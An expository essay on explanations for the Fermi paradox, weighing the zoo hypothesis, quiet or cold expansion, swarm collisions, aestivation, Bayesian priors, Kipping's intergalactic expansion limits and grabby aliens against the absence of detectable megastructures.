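A government that rules one species has no authority over others, so a shared policy would need some kind of treaty. The best-known proposal is the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball put forward in 1973. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) describes it as the idea that one or more civilisations know about us and could reach us, but have decided not to disturb us or reveal themselves. They might be protecting us, studying us or waiting for us to mature. Some versions include a "Galactic Club" that makes and enforces the rules. Any member or outsider that disagreed could end the silence by sending one message.

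Thomas Hair argued in 2011 that the first civilisation could have supplied the common culture. In Hair's model, it might have had the Galaxy to itself for as long as 300 million years, and could have influenced each newcomer from the start. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, replied that civilisations are separated in space as well as time. Forgan tested each link in this "chain of culture" with the quantity

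H = c²t² − d²

where t is the time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next, and d is the distance between them. If H is negative, the newcomer becomes able to receive messages before any signal from its predecessor can arrive, and so develops its own customs. In Forgan's simple model, with up to 10,000 civilisations, H kept switching between positive and negative. In a more detailed simulation in which civilisations were rare, the chain broke at least once in each of 30 runs.

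These results may make the chain look weaker than it is. Light crosses the ring of stars in the simple model in about 60,000 years, so a link breaks only if two successive civilisations arise within that time of each other. Forgan's conversion between distance and time also looks wrong. He takes an H of 2,000 square kiloparsecs to mean that a civilisation could send signals for about 50 million years before its successor was ready to receive them. But the square root of H is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light covers in 150,000 years. Forgan also acknowledges that if a civilisation's immediate predecessor failed to reach it, it might hear from an older one that was still transmitting.

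Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques*, counted how many separate groups civilisations would form. Each group has a leader, and a newcomer joins if the leader's signals arrive before the newcomer becomes advanced and both civilisations survive long enough to communicate. When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and most of them arose within about a million years of each other, the number of groups settled at around three, even with more than 1,000 civilisations. When they arose over roughly 100 million years, nearly every civilisation was alone unless there were more than 300 of them.

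With 500 civilisations, a single club formed only if they lasted at least 250,000 years on average. Forgan concludes that in general all civilisations would have to last much longer than a million years and arise fairly close together in time. No known process would synchronise their emergence so well. Gamma-ray bursts might reset the development of life on many planets at once, but they could sterilise planets only within a few thousand parsecs.

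The models count a civilisation as a member of a group once it can hear the leader, which favours the zoo hypothesis because a civilisation could hear a rule and still disobey it. Forgan notes that a group may also abandon its treaties as new members join or conditions change. If a single policy did cover the Galaxy, he thinks somebody would probably have imposed it by political or military means. The zoo hypothesis would then depend on how fast enforcers can travel, not on how fast a signal can. Enforcers travelling at 0.1c would need about 650,000 years to cross the region in the 2016 model. A first civilisation with Hair's head start would have ample time for this, but it would itself have to expand across the Galaxy.

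A club that protects the Earth would also explain only Fact A. Its members would have to leave only our planetary system alone, and could enclose as many other stars as they liked. To explain the absence of megastructures, the club would have to limit what its members build at home, or make them hide it. It also could not govern other galaxies, since a message to Andromeda and the reply would take about five million years. Each galaxy would therefore need its own club with the same rules.

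### Restraint that could last

Only two arrangements seem able to hold a civilisation back for millions of years. One is a ban that takes effect before the first interstellar launch. The LessWrong post *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* argues that government must come before settlement because light-speed delays would otherwise divide humanity permanently. This reasoning is sound for other stars, though Mars is much too close for it to apply. Within a planetary system, a government could watch the places where people build large engines and intercept a ship while it was still accelerating. It would also have to limit settlement of the outermost comets, because some of them orbit so far out that messages would take months or longer.

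Such a ban could survive changes of ruler, but not a long collapse of government that left anyone able to launch. It would also have to arise separately on every world that reached this stage, and then hold for millions of years. Hanson gives a reason why many governments might choose a ban, but not why all of them would unite in time. If there have been many civilisations, the explanation again depends on all of them independently making the same choice.

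The other arrangement is enforcement by machines stationed at every star from which anyone might launch. One early civilisation could then impose its policy on all later ones without each needing its own ban, provided its guards arrived before anyone launched. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) cites a study by Forgan which found that probes built to hunt other probes do not meaningfully reduce their numbers. That study concerns the hunting of probes that have already launched, and a guard that destroys the first ship before it leaves has an easier task. However, the guard would have to act while the local inhabitants were still weak, because a civilisation with the energy of its whole star could probably overpower it.

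Machines of this kind would be the product of an expansion that had already reached every system, including ours, so they would not support the view that nobody expands. They would prevent anyone else from following. Since they would need only enough energy to watch and occasionally strike, they could do this without building anything that our infrared surveys would detect.

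## Expansion that leaves no visible megastructures

Machine guards could watch every star in the Galaxy on so little energy that no infrared survey would notice them. Other kinds of expansion might be just as hard to see. A civilisation might settle many stars but use little power at each, shed its heat at a very low temperature, leave behind structures that soon fall apart, or put off most of its activity until the universe is colder. The fourth premise of the argument from absence would then fail, because an expansion that had not reached the Earth might not be visible from here.

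### Settling the Galaxy on very little power

The energy needed to spread is tiny compared with the energy of a star. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives the example of a 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, which has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. Ignoring engine losses and braking, a settlement could launch one such probe a year with an average power of 1.4 megawatts, about what a large wind turbine produces. If each of the Galaxy's hundred billion stars had one such settlement, their launches would together use less power than the Earth receives from the Sun.

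Ten kilograms is very little for a machine that has to start an industry from raw rock. With Freitas's 500-tonne payload, each settlement would need about 71 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. The settlers could also use far more power than this without being detected. If a settlement at every star used 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times humanity's present power, the Galaxy would emit 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its starlight as waste heat. The most sensitive search of other galaxies could reliably detect only swarms that intercepted at least several per cent of a galaxy's starlight.

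A galaxy full of settlements can therefore look empty. It is harder to explain why the settlers would stop at that level when more energy would help with almost any goal.

### The quiet expansion proposal

The same paper offers one answer. It defines a threshold, "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", which a civilisation crosses when its industry beyond the home planet can maintain and extend itself with little help from living beings. This requires artificial intelligence that can plan long operations unsupervised, robots that can build and repair, the ability to use local materials and make critical parts away from home, computers that run for centuries, and probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars. The threshold is far below Type II, and the paper's guess is that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it.

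The paper argues that past this point, at least some civilisations would expand. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion installations within a few million years. Most civilisations might choose not to expand, but their values would differ, and a few would want a backup, an archive or a closer look at living planets. A civilisation that preferred to stay home and compute could still spare a tiny share of its resources for probes.

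If such a civilisation had arisen within reach long ago, its machines should be in or near the Solar System. The paper concludes that probably no such civilisation did. It explains Fact A by rarity rather than hidden visitors, because rarity does not require many civilisations to agree on secrecy or restraint.

The paper separately predicts that expansion would be quiet, carried out by small probes that lie dormant for long periods, communicate rarely, avoid disturbing living worlds and copy themselves only within strict limits. The probes might carry genomes or embryos as well as records. If nobody nearby ever crossed the threshold, we don't need this quietness to explain why we see nothing in our part of the Galaxy. It matters mainly for more distant regions and other galaxies.

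The proposal rejects universal refusal to travel because a small minority could seed a large region, but a small minority of settlements that kept adding collectors could likewise make a galaxy visible. Isolated exceptions would not matter much, since if one settlement in a thousand enclosed its star, the galaxy would re-emit only about 0.1 per cent of its light. But a settlement that wants more energy may found colonies that want it too, and its quiet neighbours would be leaving almost all of their starlight unused. The paper relies on local audits and on a founder who can shut down any installation, which would be hard to enforce across light years. The proposal therefore requires nearly every lineage in nearly every galaxy surveyed to stay quiet, which is a weaker assumption than that nobody ever travels, but still a large one.

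The paper predicts several kinds of evidence:

- few or no galaxies that turn most of their starlight into heat;
- small, probably inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits;
- local oddities at nearby planets, such as lights on the night side or unnatural patterns of dust;
- short, weak signals that are aimed in one direction and do not repeat;
- biospheres that somebody appears to have engineered.

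Finding an artefact would support the claim that expansion is quiet. According to the paper, finding none, even with very sensitive searches, would strengthen the claim that nobody nearby crossed the threshold. Either result fits the proposal, so only a loud galaxy would count clearly against it. Searches for artefacts have barely begun, so the absence of machines from the Solar System is much less certain than Fact A.

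### Making waste heat colder

A civilisation that wants most of its star's light has a harder problem, because it has to get rid of the same amount of energy as heat. It could make the heat colder and so harder to detect. But the power that a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so a colder sphere has to be much larger. Cooling from 255 K to 60 K takes

(255 / 60)⁴ ≈ 326

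times the area, and therefore about 18 times the radius. Around the Sun, the radius would grow from 2.4 times that of the Earth's orbit to 43 times, well beyond Neptune. The glow would then peak near 48 microns, more than twice the longest wavelength that WISE observed.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would require roughly the mass of the Earth. At 43 times that distance, where the shell would be at about 60 K, the same thickness would require about 1,850 Earths. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) gives a formula for how light a material can be before sunlight blows it away, and the minimum is about 0.8 grams per square metre. A 60 K sphere made of such material would need only a little more matter than Mercury contains. The laws of physics therefore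 allow cold spheres, though nobody knows whether such a flimsy sheet could do anything useful.

Conservation of energy rules out most alternatives. Sending the energy back to the star doesn't help, because the star would warm up and return it. If the energy were beamed elsewhere, whoever used it would produce the heat instead. Wright mentions the more exotic possibility of turning the energy into mass, perhaps as antimatter. At perfect efficiency, the Sun's output would make about four million tonnes of matter and antimatter every second. Collecting less light would be a much easier way to produce less heat.

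### Why costly mass favours warm spheres

Wright asks how a civilisation would arrange its collectors if matter were expensive. In the ideal case, the share of starlight that a complete sphere can turn into useful work is

η = 1 − T / T*

where T is the sphere's temperature and T* the star's. For a star at 6,000 K and a sphere at 300 K, that is already 95 per cent. The wasted share shrinks only as the fourth root of the sphere's mass, so halving it takes 16 times as much material. Cooling a sphere from 255 K to 60 K would raise the useful work from about 96 to 99 per cent.

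Computers gain more from the cold because each operation can use less energy. Even so, the 326-fold increase in area would let them do only about 4.4 times as many operations. A civilisation with that much material could instead build hundreds of warm spheres around other stars. Wright concludes that builders with limited material would make small, warm spheres, which supports the assumption behind the infrared searches.

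A civilisation with very little material would do best to put its collectors as close to the star as they can survive. They would receive so much more light there that their lower efficiency would hardly matter. They would also glow at shorter wavelengths, where the star is bright. A swarm that covers 1 per cent of a Sun-like star makes it look about seven times as bright at 12 microns if the swarm is at 300 K, but only twice as bright at 1,000 K and about a fifth brighter at 2,000 K. A small, hot swarm could therefore be easier to miss than a warm one with the same covering fraction.

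Cold outer layers would be worthwhile only for activities that use more energy than the theoretical minimum, such as keeping a biosphere alive. Robert Bradbury, a writer on future computing, imagined a "Matrioshka brain" made of nested shells, each running on the heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that the inner shells add nothing for ideal computers, but less efficient activities could use the same energy several times. Five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K could do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output. Only the outermost shell's heat would escape, and at 10 K it would be far too cold for WISE to detect. But each new shell would need roughly 80 to 120 times the area of the one inside it.

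The extra material needed for a cold sphere is therefore a reason to expect most spheres, but not all, to be warm. A civilisation might still build a cold one if it had plenty of matter and wanted a great deal of computing, or if it wanted to hide. Cold spheres could explain the missing heat only if nearly every civilisation that enclosed stars on a large scale chose to build them.

### Swarms that grind themselves to dust

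A Dyson swarm might also disappear after its builders did. Lacki calculates what happens when nobody steers the collectors any more. If their orbits are random, the average time before one of them is hit is roughly

t ≈ P / 2πF

where P is the orbital period and F the covering fraction. For a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is about two months.

Every collision in a swarm of collectors creates new projectiles, which hasten the swarm's destruction. Material as strong as a present-day satellite shatters in collisions at around 0.3 kilometres per second, while objects at the Earth's distance from the Sun orbit at 30 kilometres per second. The first collisions produce fragments too small to break an intact collector, but these fragments blast craters in it and throw out pieces large enough to do so. In Lacki's simulations, this cascade destroys a swarm with random orbits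 in a small fraction of the time that would otherwise pass before a collector's first hit.

| Host star | Average wait for a first hit | Time to destroy a full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Red dwarf | 18 hours | 10 minutes |
| Sun-like star | 2 months | 2 days |
| Red giant | 8.5 years | 2.3 years |

These figures are for swarms that receive as much light as the Earth does. Better materials would slow the process, but even the strongest material that chemical bonds allow would break at about 11 kilometres per second.

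Lacki suggests that sensible builders would nest circular belts inside one another instead of using random orbits, with each belt tilted slightly from the next so that neighbours moved almost in step. Such a swarm would be safe until something disturbed its orbits. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's gravity would destroy it within a few hundred thousand years. If the swarm consisted of massive habitats, its own gravity would disrupt it in several thousand years. Uneven heating by starlight also pushes collectors off course, at a rate that depends on their design. Most abandoned swarms would be gone within a few million years.

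The wreckage would not last either. Its dust would briefly dim the star and glow in the infrared. Light pressure from a star like the Sun would then blow the smallest grains away in about one orbit. Around a faint red dwarf, collisions would continue until only gas was left.

Searches are therefore unlikely to find the remains of dead civilisations. If one star in a thousand has had a complete swarm in the past ten billion years, and each swarm outlasted its builders by a million years, only about one star in ten million would have a ruin today. The five million stars in the 2024 Hephaistos search would then contain an average of 0.5 ruins. Lacki adds that the region where a planet could have liquid water may be one of the worst places to look for a long-lived swarm, because giant planets often disturb that region.

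Builders could protect a swarm by removing the planets. The Sun emits enough energy in a few days to take the Earth apart, and enough in decades to eject Jupiter. Lacki raises the possibility that an expanding civilisation could clear whole galaxies of planets, leaving life nowhere to start again if the civilisation then died. This has not happened in the Solar System, which still has its planets.

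Collisions are much less of a threat to a civilisation that is still alive. Lacki finds that the pressure of sunlight alone might be enough to correct the orbits in a system like ours, if someone or some machine kept making small adjustments. Collisions can therefore hide a settled galaxy only if its inhabitants stop maintaining their swarms. If every settlement stopped soon after it was founded, a wave of destruction would follow the settlement front and leave only a thin band of glowing stars. But a single lineage that maintained its swarms could fill the galaxy with waste heat.

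### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017, Sandberg and colleagues proposed that civilisations might have already expanded and then gone dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. It starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy of kT ln 2 for erasing one bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. The coldest surroundings widely available are the background radiation that fills space, now at about 3 K. This radiation cools as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the expansion itself. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

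That gain is the theoretical maximum. At such temperatures a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from one erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider a working temperature of 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, which by the same formula gives a gain of about 300 million. Space will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years.

The aestivation hypothesis requires civilisations to arise early, expand over a large volume, agree among themselves to lie dormant, and hold their territory while they wait. They would leave machines behind to stop anyone from wasting resources, for example by enforcing a ban on self-replicating probes. The hypothesis could then avoid the monocultural fallacy of assuming that all civilisations behave alike, provided that the machines reached every star before a rival became strong.

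Sandberg and colleagues argue that a dormant civilisation that can later convert matter completely into energy would have too little reason to build Dyson spheres in the meantime, because a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its life. If the civilisation can only fuse hydrogen, which releases about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy, starlight wastes about a tenth of its supply. It might still try to reduce larger losses, for instance by preventing the formation of massive stars that would collapse into black holes. The hypothesis predicts that astronomers would find fewer of these wasteful processes than nature should produce, or clumps of galaxies more massive than standard cosmology allows.

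Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting while it has other places to put its heat. To erase a bit, a computer has to move entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to move it into surroundings at temperature T, but any system below its maximum entropy can absorb it, not just the background radiation.

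A civilisation with one hot body and one cold one can run an engine between them to power erasures, putting the disorder into the colder body until both reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends only on how far the pair was from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation can do this work today without losing anything later. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, including those between hot stars and cold planets. Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that erasures could use a resource other than energy, but assumed that making a suitable store of it would take work unless an untapped natural one already existed.

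Bennett and colleagues agree that patience pays eventually. Once everything within reach has settled to one temperature, only the difference from the sky remains. A body of heat capacity C can then power

N = C (β − 1 − ln β) / (k ln 2)

erasures, where β is its temperature divided by the sky's. At 300 K under a 3 K sky, the bracket is about 94. Under a sky at 0.003 K it is about 100,000, so waiting multiplies the yield by roughly a thousand. But a civilisation reaches this stage only after it has taken control of all accessible matter and used it up. Even then it could box in some of the background radiation and use that as a fresh store, as long as it had matter left for the boxes.

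The calculation uses a simplified model, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might invalidate both sides' conclusions. Within the model, their objection removes the main reason to sleep now. It also gives a reason to act early, because every star that shines freely into space is destroying a usable temperature difference. A civilisation that acted early would capture or put out its stars, which we might be able to notice. Some might still wait for other reasons, but the 10³⁰ gain would no longer give every rational civilisation a reason to do so.

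### Missing heat and Fact A

Most of these ideas are about what a civilisation does at the stars it has reached. They can explain why infrared surveys find nothing, but not why settlers would have stayed away from the Earth.

| Idea | Missing waste heat | Fact A |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet expansion | Explained, if nearly all settlements keep using little power | Explained only if the machines avoid the Earth or, as the proposal itself assumes, none arose within reach |
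| Cold spheres | Explained, if builders accept the extra size | Not explained |
| Small, hot swarms | Explained, if they cover little of the starlight | Not explained |
| Collisions | Explained only for abandoned swarms | Not explained |
| Aestivation | Explained, if the sleepers let stars burn and their guards use little power | Explained, if the guards leave the Earth alone |

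## What the absence would imply

Bayes' theorem can be used to weigh these explanations against each other. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the chance of making that observation if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Finding no megastructures therefore counts against only those hypotheses under which we should probably have seen some.

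### Rare, restrained or unseen

Three hypotheses could explain the absence. Civilisations may be rare. They may be common but restrained, neither settling other stars nor enclosing their own. Or they may be common and expanding in ways we cannot see. The table adds a fourth hypothesis, that civilisations are common and expanding visibly. The priors are only illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no visible waste heat | Chance of Fact A | Probability given no waste heat | Probability given both |
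|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 30% | 1 | 1 | 59% | 73% |
| Common but restrained | 10% | 1 | 1 | 20% | 24% |
| Common, expanding, unseen | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Common, expanding, visible | 50% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% |

The likelihood of 0.01 under visible expansion is set high to allow for a mistake that affects every galaxy at once. Without such a mistake, if a tenth of all galaxies were full of warm swarms, the chance of finding none among the 129 galaxies that Curtis, Wright and colleagues modelled would be 0.9¹²⁹, or about one in a million. The 0.1 for Fact A is a guess at the chance that settlers who filled the Galaxy would have left the Earth alone.

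The missing heat almost rules out visible expansion, and Fact A then removes most of the probability of unseen expansion. Neither observation helps to decide between rarity and restraint, so rarity remains three times as probable as restraint, as it was at the start. Someone who instead began with 10 per cent for rarity and 30 per cent for restraint would finish with 24 and 73 per cent. Choosing between the two requires other evidence, such as how hard it is for life to begin or whether a common cause could restrain every civilisation.

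### What a null waste-heat search would mean

Wright and colleagues listed what would follow if a thorough search for warm waste heat found no civilisation spanning a galaxy. At least one of these would have to be true:

- No such civilisations exist, or they are too rare for the search to have included one.
- They exist, but all of them use too little energy for the search to detect.
- All of those with large energy supplies give off their heat at low temperatures.
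- All of them discover and use physics that hides the heat, for example by releasing it as neutrinos, turning energy into mass on a huge scale or breaking the conservation of energy.

Every item but the first requires all such civilisations to behave alike, which is a reason to give those items lower priors. A null result would also be evidence against easily tapped sources of "free" energy, because a civilisation with such a source could outshine its galaxy, and WISE could have detected it at a great distance.

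Wright and colleagues add that few of these possibilities would also explain why nobody has picked up a radio message, so the simplest explanation for the absence of both megastructures and messages is that we are alone. The lack of messages adds little to this argument, though, because radio searches have covered so little. Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches*, repeats an estimate that the fraction of the search space covered so far is about the same as a small swimming pool's volume relative to the Earth's oceans.

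Haqq-Misra asks whether a given technosignature lies within the region our instruments cover and whether we would recognise it. The James Webb Space Telescope could detect industrial pollutants in the atmosphere of the planet TRAPPIST-1 e if they were abundant. But no present or foreseeable observatory could detect a belt of satellites like the Earth's around the same planet, so the probability of not finding one is 1 whether or not it exists.

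If Hart was right that spacefaring civilisations quickly fill their galaxies, then a lack of full galaxies means such civilisations are extremely rare everywhere. Wright and colleagues point out that if he was wrong, the Milky Way could have many civilisations that seldom leave home, and looking for them there would be more worthwhile than he thought.

### How surprising an empty Galaxy is

The prior for rarity matters too much to rest on a guess. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the Galaxy seems surprisingly empty only because people claim to know more than they do. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, using a single best guess for each.

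"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars to show how single estimates can mislead. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in the galaxy. The chance that a galaxy with this average has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves about 21 per cent of galaxies empty, because a few low draws can make the product tiny and the midpoint calculation leaves out that possibility.

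For the real Galaxy, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor at random from published estimates. This gave a 30 per cent chance that the expected number of detectable civilisations is below one. They then used their own judgement of what science knows. The number they were least sure of was the rate at which life begins on suitable planets, to which they gave an uncertainty of 50 orders of magnitude (one standard deviation). The average number of civilisations came out at 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. There was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Only after this did they take the absence into account:

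| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation among 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in the survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The waste-heat survey adds so little partly because the calculation assumes a 50 per cent chance that using a whole galaxy's energy is impossible. The 99.6 per cent figure depends on assuming that civilisations settle their surroundings. If there is a 10 per cent chance that some common cause keeps every civilisation at home, the same calculation gives roughly 91 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, it gives 68 per cent.

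The figure of fifty orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a biologist might defend a much smaller one. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact number. With the most optimistic published value for every other factor, there was still a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. An empty Galaxy is therefore unsurprising even if nothing restrains civilisations. Restraint isn't needed to explain the emptiness, though this isn't evidence against it.

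### One expansion in a million galaxies

If ships can cross between galaxies, an expansion that began in any of a large number of them could have reached us. Kipping calculated how rare such expansions must be for much of the universe to remain untouched. The model has only three parameters:

- the spawn rate, λ, which is how often a galaxy produces a self-spreading expansion that leaves no room for observers like us;
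- the speed, u, at which the expansion spreads;
- the start time, before which no expansion can begin.

Kipping calls such an expansion an "infection". It might consist of self-replicating probes, settlers or something nobody has thought of. A galaxy can produce one itself, or a front from another galaxy can reach it. By today, the expected number of expansions to have reached a typical galaxy is

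X = λT + (4π/3) λn ∫ r³ dt

where T is the time since the start, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and r is the distance that a front launched at time t has covered by now. The first term counts expansions that began in the galaxy itself and the second counts fronts from elsewhere. The calculation of r allows for the expansion of the universe. If expansions start at random, the chance that a galaxy has escaped all of them is exp(−X), so the filled fraction of the universe is

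f = 1 − exp(−X)

Kipping uses two start times, 7.3 billion and 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has rocky planets, so such planets already existed 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Adding the roughly 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce us gives the later, cautious start time. Kipping considers the earlier one more realistic, since rocky planets may have formed sooner and other species may have evolved faster.

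| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Half the universe is filled if one expansion has begun per |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 galaxies (2.4 × 10¹⁶ stars) |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 million galaxies (10¹⁷ stars) |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion galaxies (10²⁰ stars) |

Such rare events are enough because each front covers so much space. A front launched at 0.1c at the earlier start time would by now have swept through roughly three million galaxies. Raising the spawn rate λ tenfold is enough to take the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full, because X is proportional to λ and only has to rise from ln 2, or 0.69, to 6.9. At 0.1c, one expansion per 100,000 galaxies would leave only a thousandth of the universe untouched.

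If each galaxy had produced 100 civilisations, staying below that rate would require fewer than one in ten million to start an expansion. Kipping told Universe Today that this is "by far the strongest statistical statement we can make in all of SETI" (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). But the limit applies only to expansion between galaxies that removes observers. Civilisations that fill their own galaxy and stop, or that spread everywhere but leave living planets alone, could be much more common.

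The physicist S. Jay Olson had already published a model of this kind in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Its formula for the filled fraction is almost the same, but it also covers delays before a region is fully occupied, competing strategies and the conversion of matter into radiation. These matter for predicting what we might see, but Kipping left them out because the main result doesn't need them and each gives critics something else to dispute.

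### Why we would find the Earth unsettled anyway

If settling a planet prevents intelligence from evolving there, any intelligent species that does evolve will find its planet unsettled. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where and when conditions allow. We would then observe Fact A whether expansions were rare or had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

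Fact A is still evidence against settlers who would not have prevented us from existing. We could have been here to notice settlers who arrived within the last few hundred thousand years, or who settled the asteroids and left life on Earth alone.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for selection effects. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of a reference class, a group of observers who actually exist. If this class consists of civilisations on planets that no one from elsewhere has settled, all of them observe Fact A, so Fact A has a likelihood of 1 under every hypothesis. But the choice of class is disputed. If the class also included settlers, nearly all its members would be settlers if civilisations expanded, and finding ourselves on an unsettled planet would count strongly against expansion.

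Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain who are in exactly our situation. Suppose that "common" in the worked comparison means 10,000 civilisations per galaxy and "rare" means one. The answers then differ enormously:

| Hypothesis | Fact A at face value | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 73% | 59% | 0.03% |
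| Common but restrained | 24% | 20% | 90% |
| Common, expanding, unseen | 2.4% | 20% | 9% |
| Common, expanding, visible | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |

The self-sampling assumption makes unseen expansion more plausible because Fact A no longer counts against it. The self-indication assumption makes restraint by far the most probable hypothesis, because a galaxy of 10,000 civilisations that don't expand contains the most observers who see what we see.

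Kipping applied both assumptions to the spawn rate. Under self-sampling, our existence is only weak evidence about the rate, which weakens the limit considerably. Under self-indication, if observers and expansions become more common together, the number of observers like us is proportional to λ(1 − f). This number is highest when X is 1 and about 63 per cent of the universe is filled. It is about a fiftieth as high when the universe is either 0.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent filled.

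That result depends on tying λ to the number of civilisations. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, separated the two. They write γ for the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, q for the fraction that go on to expand, and v for the speed of expansion as a share of the speed of light. The number that find themselves in an empty region is then proportional to

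γ exp(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. They treat every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely beforehand. Averaging over γ then multiplies the prior for each combination of q and v by

1 / (qv³)

Self-indication therefore favours universes in which few civilisations expand and those that do are slow. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent should become 99 per cent confident of the lower figure. If the choice is between top speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c, the slower becomes 99.9 per cent probable.

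A complete survey that found no expanding civilisations would cancel the shift in v but leave the shift in q unchanged. Slow expansions would be easy to see before they arrived, so seeing none would be evidence against them. But the survey could not separate q from γ, because it would measure only their product, the rate at which expansions begin. A low rate could mean that civilisations are rare or that few of them expand.

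These conclusions are only as reliable as the self-indication assumption, which has a well-known problem. It can justify continuing to bet on whichever theory implies more observers, even while experiments favour the other theory. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, calls the assumption the weakest link in the argument.

### Why distant galaxies are better evidence

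We could exist even if no observers had survived in other galaxies, so selection affects what we see there much less than what we see in the Milky Way. If civilisations never leave their own galaxies, selection has no effect on what we see in others, and the waste-heat surveys need no correction for it. Wright and colleagues suggested using these surveys to test whether the Milky Way is empty only because we could not have appeared in a colonised galaxy.

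If civilisations do cross between galaxies, we can see an expansion only after its light reaches us and before its ships do. For a galaxy at distance D, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, this period lasts

D/v − D/c

If a civilisation expanded towards us at half the speed of light from a galaxy 50 million light years away, we could see the expansion for 50 million years before it arrived. For a galaxy five billion light years away, that period would be five billion years. If a fast expansion had started nearby early enough for us to see it, it would probably have reached us already, so selection effects matter most for nearby galaxies.

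Olson calculates that selection hides a share v³ of possible expansions from us, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At 0.1c that is one in a thousand, so seeing none would be strong evidence that they are rare, but at 0.99c it is 97 per cent. Under self-indication, the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible is 1 − v³, or 88 per cent at 0.5c and 27 per cent at 0.9c. Testing this would take a survey of very distant galaxies, whereas the most sensitive searches so far have looked at nearby ones.

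### Grabby aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) used the same selection effect to explain why humans exist so early. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, prevents others from arising there and lasts until another grabby civilisation stops it.

In the model, life has to pass through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will far outlive the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than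 three hard steps and no suitable planet lasts longer than 50 billion years.

Their explanation is a deadline. Grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and any species that is going to appear on its own has to do so before then. They estimate the model's three parameters as follows:

- The birth rate comes from treating the present date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
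- The speed comes from the fact that we see none. Their regions would usually look much larger than the full Moon, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly.
- The number of hard steps comes from the Earth's history, and six is their middle estimate.

On these figures, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. If these civilisations change their surroundings only subtly, the speed estimate fails. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* makes this objection, and Hanson and colleagues accept the possibility. They suggest that astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

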